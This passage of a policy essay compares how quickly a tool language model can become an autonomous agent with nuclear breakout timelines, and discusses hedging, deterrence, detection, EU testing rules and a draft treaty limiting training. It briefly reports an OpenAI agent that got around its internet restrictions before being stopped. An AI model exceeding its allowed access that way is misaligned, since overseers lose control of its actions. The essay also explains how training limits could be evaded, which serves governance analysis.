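Nobody has shown that the comparison holds for an agent its owner can trust. An experienced developer that converts a model in a week and then tests it for two to seven weeks would need three to eight weeks. Before June 2025, US intelligence estimated that Iran would need three to six months to build a nuclear device. On these figures the agent would be faster, but the difference could be less than a factor of two, and Holdren's lowest estimate for the device falls within the agent's range. A company building its first agent might also need several rounds of repair and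 testing, and no published cases show how many.

If the developer starts from nothing, the claim is false. xAI needed two years, which is longer than the year the 2015 deal was meant to guarantee. A fairer comparison is with a country that also starts from nothing. The Manhattan Project took about three years, from 1942 to the first test in July 1945. Both efforts take years, and the AI developer spends almost all of that time getting the model.

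An agent that completes half its tasks may already be worth running for someone who can check the results or ignore the failures, whereas a bomb that doesn't explode has almost no military use. This weakens the objection that such an agent is like enriched uranium without a detonator, with the slow work of making it reliable still to be done. The objection does hold for a bank that wants an agent to make payments.

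What counts as a finished weapon also varies. The Arms Control Association expected Iran to need months to build a crude device and a year or more to build a missile warhead. Holdren points out that uranium at 60% can explode without further enrichment, and that Iran's stockpile could have made four or five such weapons, each too heavy for a missile. But even the crudest weapon needs a working device, which takes a lot of building, so a lower standard shortens the work by months at most. An agent that meets the lowest standard needs only a loop and a model that can already use it.

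### One bomb and many agents

Each nuclear weapon needs its own uranium, and Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60% would run out after nine or ten weapons. In Goldston's calculation, a single cascade would take 226 days to enrich enough for nine, although more centrifuges would shorten this.

An agent needs no new material. Kimi-Dev has 72 billion parameters, and at two bytes each its file is 144 gigabytes. A connection that carries 10 gigabits a second can send that in about two minutes, and each machine that receives it can pass it on. If every machine sends one copy at a time, the number holding the model doubles every two minutes, and ten doublings are enough for 1,024 machines:

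2 minutes × log₂ 1,024 = 20 minutes.

In practice, loading the model and connecting the agents to their tools takes longer, but the supply of chips is usually what limits the number of agents. The comparison with Iran therefore depends partly on how many agents the owner needs. A single bomb can change a military balance, whereas one agent with the ability of one programmer changes very little. Ten thousand such agents might matter a great deal, and their owner could have them within hours of the first if the chips were ready.

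Theft also differs because a model can be copied. The thief and the owner then both have everything the training produced, whereas a country that steals uranium leaves its victim with less.

### Development that speeds itself up

A capable tool model can help convert itself into an agent, whereas enriched uranium doesn't help anyone design a bomb. As the resulting agent improves, it can take over more of the work on its next version, so an estimate based on how fast people work today may be too long.

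A simple calculation gives an idea of the effect. Suppose a conversion would take 100 days at the team's initial speed, and that the team's speed rises evenly with progress until it is working four times as fast at the end. When a fraction *x* of the work is done, the speed is 1 + 3*x* times the original, so the whole job takes

100 × ∫₀¹ d*x* / (1 + 3*x*) = 100 × (ln 4) / 3 ≈ 46 days.

If AI can't shorten 40 of those 100 days, perhaps because people have to read test records, the other 60 shrink to about 28 and the job takes 68 days. The fixed part soon accounts for most of the total, which is another reason a careful owner gains less than a reckless one.

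The fourfold speed-up is invented, but scores on Rank and colleagues' tests show that agents became much better at post-training small models for narrow tasks during 2026.

Nuclear programmes also speed up with experience, though more slowly. US officials said that if Iran had returned to the limits of the 2015 deal after running more advanced centrifuges for several years, it would have needed less than a year to produce the material for a bomb. The deal could remove machines and uranium, but Iranian engineers would still have known what they had learned from running the centrifuges.

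### Whether anyone would notice in time

*The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) recounts that inspectors had access to all of Iran's declared enrichment plants until June 2025. They could weigh the uranium, and missing material would have been a warning. That check no longer works, because inspectors are shut out and Iran keeps its 60% enriched uranium in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, which are easy to move. A model is even harder to account for, because its file fits on a portable drive and an inspector who finds it in its proper place still can't tell whether someone has copied it.

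A nuclear test also leaves evidence that other countries can detect. After the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that nothing similar is likely to reveal the first superintelligent AI, and that governments may take a long time to agree that it exists. The article is about a much more powerful system than a newly converted agent. Converting a tool model into an agent would leave even less of a trace, because the training may need only 60 chips for two hours, a tiny fraction of what a large data centre runs all day.

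Training the original model is much easier to detect than converting it. Training takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity over weeks or months, although outsiders may still not know what the chips are doing. In both technologies, the last stage of work tends to be the best hidden. Iran's work on a nuclear device would probably have taken place at secret sites, but it would have lasted months, giving spies and defectors some time to expose it, whereas a conversion could be finished the afternoon it began.

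An AI breakout would also have more possible suspects than a nuclear one. The scientists of the Manhattan Project and its Soviet counterpart worked in isolation under government control. As the Modern War Institute article notes, private companies lead the development of AI, and some publish their models for anyone to use. An intelligence agency that can watch a few enrichment plants can't watch everyone who has downloaded a model.

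Suppose two countries pause AI development and one cheats in secret. The other is exposed until it responds to the alarm or the pause ends, whichever is sooner, and Gan argues that it is safe only if that period is shorter than the time the cheater needs to catch up. In Gan's model, growing stocks of chips steadily shorten the catch-up time, from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months a year later. A country that needs nine months to respond is therefore safe at the start but no longer safe after a year, if the pause still has at least nine months to run. The 2015 deal avoided this problem for a time by limiting Iran's centrifuges and uranium, which kept the time Iran needed to make enough material for a bomb at a year or more. US officials expected that time to start shortening once those limits began to expire, in January 2026.

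A conversion that takes hours fails Gan's condition for any response that requires governments to meet. Even the company running the computers might be too slow. In September, OpenAI took more than two and a half hours to stop the agent that got around its internet restrictions, longer than Moonshot needed to train its repair tool as an agent. OpenAI's new central control works much faster, but someone must first recognise what the job is doing and want to stop it. The owner of a converted model may not want to, having perhaps ordered the conversion.

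## What a short path means for keeping agents in reserve

A developer that can convert a tool model into an agent within weeks may not have to keep agents running to have them in an emergency. It could keep a strong tool model, along with the software, practice tasks and staff for converting it, and use agents only if a rival's agents or some other threat made them necessary. Many governments have made a similar choice about nuclear weapons, which writers on nuclear strategy call hedging.

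### Hedging, latency and the threshold

In the 1960s, some analysts expected dozens of countries to build nuclear weapons, but only ten ever have. In his winter 2002–03 article *Never Say Never Again*, Ariel Levite gave most of the credit to the United States for creating a political climate that encouraged governments to hold back. But many of those governments hedged, keeping the option open by taking a course between pursuing nuclear weapons and renouncing them.

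*Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) defines the terms more exactly. A country hedges if it deliberately develops the means to build nuclear weapons but chooses to go no further for now. It has latency if the same means arise as a by-product of something else, such as a nuclear power industry, and it has no plan to use them for weapons. A threshold state is the most advanced kind of hedger, able to make at least one bomb within about three to six months of deciding to. A country that has made the parts of a bomb has passed the threshold, even if it hasn't assembled them. Other writers use "latency" for the ability itself, whatever the owner intends, and the word has that wider meaning below.

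In AI, a company has latency if its tool model is good enough to convert into an agent. It hedges if it deliberately keeps what it needs to convert the model quickly but doesn't deploy any agents. A trained and tested agent stored on a disk is like the unassembled bomb, because its owner only has to start it.

The leading developers already sell agents, so they have made this choice for most of their work. They may face it again with a new and more dangerous model. Other organisations face it separately for each job. An electricity company, for example, might let agents write its software but not control its network.

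### When waiting costs less than running agents

Suppose the electricity company uses a tool model to advise its engineers. It could field agents now to run and defend the network, or hold them in reserve in case attackers use agents of their own to break in. Holding back is better when

*H* > *p* × *L* × *T*.

*H* is the harm the company expects each year from running agents, such as mistaken commands that cut off customers. *p* is the chance that it will need agents in a given year, *L* is the loss for each day it waits for them, and *T* is the number of days it takes to get a usable agent. The right-hand side is therefore the expected yearly loss from waiting.

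*H* has to be net of the ordinary benefits of running agents. If agents save the company more than they cost it in a normal year, *H* is negative and the company should deploy them even if it could convert its model overnight. Gwern's argument that agents outcompete tools implies that *H* will often be negative. Hedging makes sense only for jobs where agents do more harm than good in normal times.

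To take some invented figures, let *H* be $20 million, *p* 5% and *L* $10 million. Each day of *T* then adds half a million dollars to the yearly cost of waiting:

| Days to a usable agent | Expected yearly cost of waiting | Better choice | Fielding early pays if emergencies come more often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 | $182.5 million | Field agents now | Once in 183 years |
| 49 | $24.5 million | Field agents now | Once in 25 years |
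| 14 | $7 million | Hold back | Once in 7 years |

Cutting *T* from a year to two weeks makes the expected loss from waiting 26 times smaller. A company that needs a year to get an agent should deploy one in advance even if an emergency is very unlikely. If it needs only two weeks, it can wait unless it expects an emergency at least once every seven years. The company breaks even when *T* is 40 days.

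Conversion may take only hours, but *T* lasts until the agent is usable. OpenAI's delay in 2026 was two to seven weeks, a range that includes the 40-day break-even point. An owner who can already convert a model quickly gains little from faster conversion, but faster testing could change whether keeping agents in reserve makes sense.

A reserve also has running costs, because the company must pay staff and keep chips available. If these costs are $5 million a year, holding back with a two-week path costs $12 million instead of $7 million, which is still less than the $20 million of harm.

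### Losses that the formula leaves out

The formula treats an agent as fully effective from its first day. But a company that has run agents for years knows which tasks they fail at, and its staff know when to overrule them. Suppose a newly fielded agent prevents only half of the losses during its first 100 days because the company lacks this experience. That is as costly as waiting another 50 days, so a 14-day path is in effect a 64-day one. The yearly cost of waiting rises to $32 million, and the company should field agents now.

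The formula also assumes that every day of delay costs the same and that the losses stop once the agent is working. If attackers destroy large transformers in the first two days, an agent that is ready on day 14 can't save them. A 5% yearly chance of losing $400 million this way adds $20 million to the yearly cost of holding back, whether *T* is two weeks or a year. Only a path shorter than two days would reduce that $20 million, which in practice means having an agent ready.

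But losses that build up slowly make a short path more valuable than the formula suggests. If the daily loss starts at zero and rises by an amount *g* each day, the total loss after *T* days is *gT*²/2. Shortening the path from 365 days to 14 then divides the total loss by about 680 instead of 26. A company losing customers to a rival's agents might face this kind of loss, since it would lose little in the first weeks.

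Running agents can also cause irreversible harm. An agent with control of the network could damage the same transformers by mistake. This harm belongs in *H*, and it may be the main reason to keep agents in reserve.

### Keeping a reserve ready

In an emergency, managers may abandon the plan to test an agent before using it. Suppose testing takes 13 of the company's 14 days. In normal times, the expected cost of that wait is only $6.5 million a year, but once an attack has begun, the wait costs $130 million. If managers believe an untested agent has a one-in-five chance of making a $500 million mistake that testing would have prevented, skipping the tests has an expected cost of $100 million and looks cheaper.

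The company can remove this temptation by converting the model and testing the agent in advance. But it then has an agent in storage, which is much less restrained than having a tool model and a plan. It also has to repeat the work whenever it changes the model, because good results for one version may not carry over to the next, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra.

A company that has never tried a conversion may not know its own *T*. Levite and Dalton note that experts inside a nuclear programme know every part of it but have often never put the parts together, so they may underestimate how long that will take. They may also tell their leaders what those leaders want to hear, as when Iraq's nuclear scientists promised Saddam Hussein progress that was not technically possible.

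Iraq also shows the risk of waiting until a crisis to start the last stage. Fuhrmann (2024), in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, recounts that Saddam began a crash programme right after invading Kuwait in August 1990 and hoped to have a weapon by April 1991. Iraq had spent much of the previous decade building up its nuclear plants. The American-led coalition won the war in February, and Fuhrmann doubts that Iraq would have met its deadline even if the fighting had lasted longer.

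Even a modest chance of a long delay can change the decision. If the electricity company thinks there is a 70% chance that conversion and testing take 14 days and a 30% chance that they take 120, the average is about 46 days. Waiting then costs $23 million a year, and the company should field agents now. A rehearsal in a sandbox would show which figure is right. If it is 14 days, the company could safely go back to holding agents in reserve. Rehearsing on an older model would be less risky but would provide weaker evidence about the newest one.

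Reserves also decay. According to Levite and Dalton, the material for a bomb lasts well, but facilities, knowledge and staff don't, and governments that try to reach the threshold cheaply may compromise on safety or reliability. A model's weights don't degrade, but the scaffold has to work with the company's current software, and engineers who never practise converting a model will forget how or find other jobs. Engineers who do practise may push to go further. Levite and Dalton warn that technical staff can go further than officials have authorised, and that success in reaching the threshold creates pressure to cross it.

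### "AI latency" for Europe

Using a reserve for ordinary work is one way to stop it from decaying. *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) proposes this for European countries, which depend on American companies for the most capable models. Europe would go on using those models but stay able to build a "good enough" replacement quickly if it lost access. The paper calls this "AI latency" and cites Japan, which has a large nuclear industry and plutonium stocks but no bomb.

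Under the plan, a permanent laboratory would adapt open-weight models and distill smaller ones from them, as Singapore's SEA-LION programme does. Governments would invest in shared computing and data, and train people in every stage of building a model. Governments would also buy some open-source software, practise switching between suppliers, and agree in advance on what counts as an emergency, such as sudden export restrictions. Ward-Jackson and McBride think that without such an agreement, governments would still be arguing when they needed to act. They want a coalition of willing countries to begin without waiting for the whole continent.

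The alternative is to build everything in Europe, which Ward-Jackson and McBride estimate would cost $300 billion over a decade, or $30 billion a year. With a 5% yearly chance of losing access and a 90-day wait for a replacement, the hedging formula suggests this would pay only if each day without the foreign models cost Europe more than roughly $6.7 billion. Both inputs are guesses, but the gap between the two strategies is large.

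This kind of latency insures Europe against losing access to AI, but it doesn't insure anyone against hostile agents. A replacement weaker than the leading models might do badly against attackers who still had them. This latency also doesn't involve restraint, since Ward-Jackson and McBride want Europe to use AI as widely as possible in the meantime. An owner who holds agents back because they are dangerous can't keep the staff in practice by running agents on real work, and must rely on rehearsals instead.

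### When rivals also hold back

Two rivals may each prefer not to field agents as long as the other doesn't. Each then needs assurance that the other is still holding back, which is hard to give when a tool model can quickly be made into an agent. A country that has kept its promise not to field agents could still break it within days. Its rival knows this, and so can infer little from past restraint about what the country will do next month.

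Nuclear strategists have argued over a similar problem for decades. In *The Abolition* (1984), the disarmament advocate Jonathan Schell proposed that the nuclear powers dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them. Under this arrangement, which he called weaponless deterrence, accidents would become less likely, and no government would gain by attacking, because its victim could rearm and retaliate.

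Fuhrmann describes replies from several strategists who expected the opposite. Kenneth Waltz thought that in a crisis, "States would hasten to equip themselves with nuclear weapons" before a rival could gain from being first. Herman Kahn called such a race a mobilization war, in which the side that mobilised best could dominate the other. Thomas Schelling had already warned in 1962 that a country might start a war only because it feared its opponent was about to rearm.

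The same disagreement applies to agents. Suppose country A secretly converts a model and country B notices nothing until *w* days after A fields its agents. B then needs its own *T* days to catch up, so A is the only one with agents for

*w* + *T* days.

If B takes 30 days to notice and 14 to convert and test, A's lead lasts 44 days. If converting and testing took B a year, the lead would last 395 days. A short path therefore makes cheating less rewarding, as Schell would expect. But it also leaves B less time to notice A's preparations and to protest, threaten or bargain before A has a working agent.

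Whether 44 days matters depends on what A can do with them. If A's agents only make its economy slightly more productive, B can catch up and little has changed. If the agents can disable the computers that B needs for its own conversion, B may never catch up, and Waltz's fear applies.

B can shorten A's possible lead by watching more closely or by reducing its own *T*. The quickest way to reduce *T* is to store tested agents, which would cut the lead to 30 days. But A would then have the same reason to store agents, and each would trust the other's promise less. Two countries that began with tool models could end up with large stocks of finished agents, even if neither had planned to use them. A longer *T* would reassure a rival, but it would also make a country slower to respond if that rival broke its promise.

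Reassurance has been difficult even where inspectors could see a good deal. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, note that countries with no interest in nuclear weapons may struggle to convince their neighbours of this in tense regions. They count 32 countries that have at some time been able to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Ten went on to get nuclear weapons, 17 others had a weapons programme at some point, and five never had one. A neighbour that assumed all of them would get nuclear weapons would have been wrong about most, but it could not have known in advance which ones.

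### Whether a reserve deters

The analysis so far treats the chance of an emergency as fixed, but a reserve might change it. Attackers may leave the electricity company alone if they know it could have agents within two weeks. Or they may instead attack sooner, before the agents are ready. The nuclear record is the best available evidence on which effect is stronger, although it covers decisions by governments, not companies.

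Fuhrmann describes three ways in which a country without nuclear weapons can use its ability to build them:

- It can threaten to build them if another country challenges it. This works only if the other country would mind.
- It can threaten a delayed attack, in which it builds a bomb during a war and then uses it.
- It can leave others in doubt about whether it already has one.

Each of Fuhrmann's three forms of deterrence has an equivalent for agents. A country could threaten to deploy agents if a rival did, or to respond to a cyberattack with agents a few weeks later. Deterrence by doubt would be the easiest, because conversion leaves so little trace that a rival could seldom be sure it hadn't already happened. But Fuhrmann considers this form the most likely of the three to provoke an attack.

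Delay weakens all such threats. An attacker may expect to win before the punishment arrives, as Germany and the Soviet Union did when they overran Poland in little more than a month in 1939. It may expect to stop the other side from building the weapon, or may care less about punishment that comes later. These problems shrink as the path gets shorter, so a reserve of agents could deter better than most nuclear reserves have. Fielding agents is also cheaper than building a bomb and easier to undo, which makes the threat more believable but a promise to hold back less believable. Fuhrmann argues that deterrence needs both to be believable. A rival that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to behave well.

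Fuhrmann tested these ideas with 20 case studies and statistical models. *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (Fuhrmann, 2025) reports that the outcome depended on restraint. Countries that could make the material for a bomb but held back had fewer crises, and their rivals were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons and moved closer to these countries in foreign policy. Countries with the same technology and an unrestrained programme deterred others less reliably and risked arms races and preventive attacks. Fuhrmann calls a programme unrestrained when leaders have decided to build the bomb, treat it as a high priority with broad support at home, and don't intend to turn back.

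Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, drew a bleaker conclusion from their own statistics, that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They expected it to do Iran's economy and security more harm than good. Christopher Ford, a former American official who once dismissed potential weapons as a poor match for real ones, takes a position in between. In *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents*, Ford (2024) grants that countries seem to gain at least some deterrence from being close to having a weapon.

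The two statistical results could both be right. If latency helps restrained countries and hurts unrestrained ones, a study that combines them could find no average benefit. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Whitlark and Mehta found that countries mostly seek this technology because of rivalries and other security worries, so latent countries would face more threats than others even if latency did deter. Fuhrmann's result has the opposite weakness, because countries with few enemies find restraint easier and would have had fewer crises anyway.

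Neither study suggests that the ability alone gives dependable protection. For agents, this means protection depends mostly on visible restraint, which a short path makes hardest to show. Fuhrmann notes that another scholar, Tristan Volpe, thinks a country can be too close to a bomb to reassure anyone. Fuhrmann disagrees that closeness itself weakens deterrence, but if Volpe is right, an owner who can convert a model into an agent in an afternoon is much too close.

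### Iran as a test case

Iran's leaders hoped that latency would protect them. Former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani predicted in 2005 that once Iran had mastered the production of nuclear fuel, its neighbours would see that attacking it "would be foolhardy". Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025 and again from February 2026. By American estimates, Iran was at the threshold, as Levite and Dalton define it, before the first attack and a little short of it before the second.

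The strikes are evidence against the idea that being close to a bomb is enough to prevent an attack. They fit Mehta and Whitlark's expectation and part of Fuhrmann's. Two months before the first strikes, Fuhrmann wrote that Iran had the technology, but that some American and Israeli officials believed it was determined to build weapons, and that this was prompting calls for a preventive attack. Fuhrmann also thought Iran might still deter an attack by threatening a delayed response or by leaving its enemies in doubt, but Iran did not deter the strikes. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (August 2026), Fuhrmann still considered Germany, the Netherlands and Japan well placed to benefit from latency.

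One case isn't enough to decide between these accounts, because nobody knows what would have happened to Iran without its nuclear programme. Its enemies might have attacked earlier or had no reason to attack at all. Iran also had missiles, armed allies across the region and decades of hostility with both attackers, any of which could have led to war.

The timing is ambiguous too. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly drew a red line at 20% enrichment in 2012, yet Israel held off for years after Iran passed it. That may show that latency deterred Israel for a while, or only that its leaders put off a hard decision, as Levite and Dalton suggest. They write that Israel finally acted after apparently concluding that Iran was moving beyond the threshold, and that it is "debatable" whether Iran would otherwise have stayed there. If Israel was right, the case shows how a rival may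 respond when a state stops hedging.

Japan has had much of the necessary technology since the 1970s, and nobody has attacked it. This is equally weak evidence for the opposite conclusion, because Japan's alliance with the United States may have protected it.

Iran itself may have concluded that it should reveal less. *Irans Nukleardoktrin im Wandel* (Zamirirad, 2026) describes a shift in its nuclear doctrine from calculated latency to calculated ambiguity, which resembles Fuhrmann's deterrence by doubt. The same change would be easier for the owner of an AI reserve to make and harder for others to reverse. Bombing a centrifuge hall can set a nuclear programme back by months or years, but a model survives as long as one copy does. The chips that run it are easier to find and destroy, so an owner who feared a preventive attack would have a reason to spread them out and hide them, leaving rivals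 with even less information.

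## What limits on AI must cover if conversion is quick

Suppose a law lets companies sell capable tool models but forbids anyone to run agents. If conversion took two years, inspectors would have time to catch a company doing it. If it takes a few hours of computing and some days of preparation, they will usually find out afterwards, if at all. Lawmakers then have to apply limits at another point: when a developer trains or releases the model, when someone acquires the chips, or when someone puts an agent to work.

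### Testing the agent that others could build

Testing a model through a chat window can badly understate what it could do as an agent. In experiments by Rank and colleagues, small base models prompted with worked examples produced hardly any correct function calls, but after a few hours of training, most of their calls were correct. A regulator who tested these models only with prompts would have missed an ability that anyone with one chip could add overnight.

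Before evaluators measure a model, they bring out as much of its ability as they can with better prompts, more computing, tools and further training. They call this elicitation. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains detailed rules on it. Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who led the drafting. The safety and security chapter, dated 10 July 2025, applies to models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones.

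Companies that sign the code must test these models with techniques such as fine-tuning and changes to "test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding, and tools". They must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors", so if a criminal group could afford a $300 fine-tuning run, the developer has to try one too. The developer must also test its safeguards against "fine-tuning attacks", which defeated some of the tamper-resistant models.

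The tests must also match how the developer expects people to use the model. If customers already run similar models as agents, and the developer can't rule out that its model will be used the same way, it has to test with equivalent scaffolds and tools. In 2026 both conditions hold for nearly any strong language model, so a developer can't avoid these tests by calling its model a tool.

The code is voluntary, as the European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but it gives developers a recognised way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission's power to enforce the act against these developers began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with it.

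Many of these ideas began in the companies' own safety frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for the AI Act and for recent laws in California and New York. Three of them deal with conversion in different ways:

- **Google.** In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, the company undertakes to seek "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" for its tests. It warns that others "may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities" than its testers do.
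- **OpenAI.** Its April 2025 framework treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's ability, as AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes. It lists long-range autonomy only as a research category. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses that label for abilities that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet its criteria for full tracking.
- **Anthropic.** Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version of 8 July, recommends that developers of the most dangerous models guard against misuse of "stolen or modified model weights". Anthropic offers this as advice to the whole industry and says it can't commit to following it alone.

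Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company's new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (Fortune, 2025). That would leave one of the main ways to turn a tool model into an agent untested.

Developers' actual practices are harder to compare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the published tests of eight developers with the EU code's requirement. It recorded, for example, weapons tests that gave a model five attempts at each question, which is much easier to arrange than a serious attempt at fine-tuning.

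Even a thorough test covers only the methods that exist when the developer runs it. Davidson and colleagues found that better scaffolds and prompts can still improve a finished model a good deal, so a model that barely passes may fail a year later. A company can then withdraw a model it hosts, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded.

A developer has to turn a tool model into an agent to test thoroughly how dangerous it would be as one. A company that has promised to hold agents back will then have one in storage, and it needs to delete that agent or protect it as carefully as a finished product.

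### A treaty that limits training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as the Singularity Institute now calls itself, would apply limits earlier, when a developer trains the model. In November 2025 its staff published a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition with these rules:

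- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 took.
- Nobody may give an existing model more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.
- Any training above 10²² FLOP needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Owners must keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips in a registered facility, where inspectors can monitor it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

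The separate limit on further training covers existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that a treaty could not stop people from running these models, but think it could prevent large modifications to them.

The draft also restricts research, because better methods would undermine the other limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. To keep pace, inspectors would have to lower the 16-chip threshold threefold each year as well, and it would reach a single chip after

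ln 16 / ln 3 ≈ 2.5 years.

The draft therefore restricts work on better ways to train general models, training across scattered chips, and faster AI chips. Research for a particular use, such as medical diagnosis, could continue if it didn't advance general ability. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

MIRI has since found a weakness in the chip rule. A developer could evade it by spreading a large training run over thousands of small sites, each below the threshold, and if inspectors found one, its owner could deny doing anything wrong. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) proposes extending registration to clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that evasion would then require five times as many sites and cost nearly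 twice as much.

### Eight hours on 16 chips

The draft would stop progress towards superintelligence but let people go on using existing models, including agents. Its limits can still serve to test a different rule, one that permits strong tool models and bans agents. Kimi-Dev's training provides the figures, at the same assumed chip efficiency as before:

| Kimi-Dev's training | FLOP | Share of the 10²² threshold | Time on 16 H100s |
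|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trajectories | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 0.04% | 9 minutes |
| All 5,016 trajectories | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 1.7% | About 8 hours |
| All 28 fine-tuning runs | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 12% | About 2 days |
| Preparatory text | 6.5 × 10²² | 650% | About 4 months |

A developer would need the inspectors' approval for the preparatory training that helped make the tool, but could then train the tool into an agent without it. Sixteen H100s are also just few enough to avoid registration. If the chips run faster by using less precise arithmetic, as Scher and colleagues assume, the full conversion takes about three hours.

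Memory is a tighter constraint than speed. Training every parameter in the usual way takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,150 gigabytes for Kimi-Dev's 72 billion, which leaves little room on 16 H100s. A much larger model wouldn't fit, but its owner could instead train a small set of added parameters, which takes far less memory.

Lowering the thresholds wouldn't help much. To catch the run with 100 trajectories, inspectors would have to monitor any job that keeps one H100 busy for two and a half hours. Scher and colleagues think that governments could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Their dispute procedure is also slow compared with conversion. According to MIRI's *Summary*, an accused country has five days to answer an inquiry, long enough for 15 full conversions in a row.

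If the model needs only a scaffold to become an agent, there is no training to detect. It is unclear whether the draft's research limits would cover scaffolds. Its definition of methods for creating frontier models excludes prompting and anything else that doesn't change a model's parameters, but its commentary includes better algorithms for running models among the advances to prevent. Enforcing a limit on scaffolds would be harder than drafting it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for officials to track many of them. They estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and many of those people could write a hundred-line scaffold.

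Inspectors inside a registered data centre would also have trouble telling a tool model from an agent. They can often distinguish training a model from running one, because training with 2025 methods sends far more data between chips. But running a tool model differs from running an agent only in the content of the requests or in what software does with the answers. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to check that nobody is creating a new AI than to check that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. This is one reason they give for stopping before anyone trains a dangerous model, and it applies equally to a tool model that would be dangerous as an agent.

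Counting chips can still limit how many agents someone runs. At the illustrative speeds used earlier, 16 chips could run 160 agents. Ten thousand agents would need 1,000 chips, so their owner would have to register a large cluster or hide 63 clusters of 16 chips. A limit on chips is therefore better at preventing a secret workforce of agents than at preventing the first agent.

### A pause set by breakout time

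Like the 2015 Iran deal, the September 2026 proposal for a pause sets its limit by time instead of by FLOP. It would permit only models at least two to three years away from dangerous capabilities, meaning the ability to improve themselves without human help or to enable an attack with a biological weapon. By the proposal's estimate, governments need about a year to react, and the remaining time is a margin for error.

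Regulators would adjust the limit as circumstances changed. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, regulators could order companies to destroy the weights of the strongest permitted model and return to its predecessor. If someone published a model above the limit, regulators could reduce the number of chips that any company may hold. Chips and models are partly interchangeable, since a team with a strong model and few chips might be as far from danger as a team with a weaker model and twice as many chips.

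This kind of pause is based on the time needed to build more capable AI, not the time needed to turn a model into an agent. Suppose regulators test a tool model through its chat window and judge that danger is three years away. If the same model were converted into an agent, it would speed up research enough for a team to reach that point in 18 months. If conversion takes a week, the true breakout time is 18 months and a week. Regulators therefore have to estimate the breakout time from the best agent that anyone could make from the permitted model. Once they do, a ban on agents adds almost nothing to the breakout time, and a country could obey the pause while running as many agents as it liked.

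The proposal's own estimates show that the two-year minimum for breakout time is hard to meet. They put self-improving AI only one to two years away at the pace of September 2026, so the leading models already fail. Destroying those models' weights would add only three to eight months, because the best open-weight models are only that far behind. If that delay is simply added to the original estimate, breakout time would be 15 to 32 months. Only the upper part of that range meets the minimum, and cuts in chips would have to make up any shortfall.

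Nobody can yet measure well how long conversion takes. Even METR's time horizons, which describe existing models, could be wrong by more than a factor of two. Forecasts should become easier to check, because the EU code requires each signatory to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds its current highest risk tier. But a regulator would have to guess the speed of a team working in secret, without the plans a company has when it forecasts its own next model.

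### Rules on use

All these proposals try to stop people from acquiring something, but governments could instead regulate what people do with it. They might require a licence before an agent can make payments or control an electricity network, make owners pay for the damage their agents do, and require agents to identify themselves to the websites and people they deal with. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) notes that the EU code already lists model identification among its examples of safety measures for agents.

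Such rules can work well even if they are easy to break. Almost anyone could drive a car without a licence, but most drivers have one. A bank or hospital has a known address, auditors, insurers and employees who might report it, so it has good reason to obey a ban on unlicensed agents even if it could make one in an afternoon. Scher and colleagues also rely on people's tendency to obey the law for their research limits, observing that most researchers "want to be law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens".

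Liability also gives owners a reason to wait for better agents. Suppose each success earns an owner $1,000, and each failure costs the owner $1,000 and other people $8,000. If the owner never has to compensate victims, an agent is profitable when it succeeds more than half the time. If the owner always has to compensate them, the agent must succeed more than 90% of the time. If victims win compensation in only a quarter of cases, the owner's expected loss per failure is $3,000 and the break-even point is 75%. Liability does little to deter a criminal who expects never to pay, or a small company that would go bankrupt before paying, unless a licence requires the company to carry insurance.

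A dishonest owner can also present an agent as a person. Having agents identify themselves is still useful, because it narrows the search. If a bank's website receives 10,000 visits from agents in a day and 9,900 of them identify themselves, its investigators have only 100 to look for.

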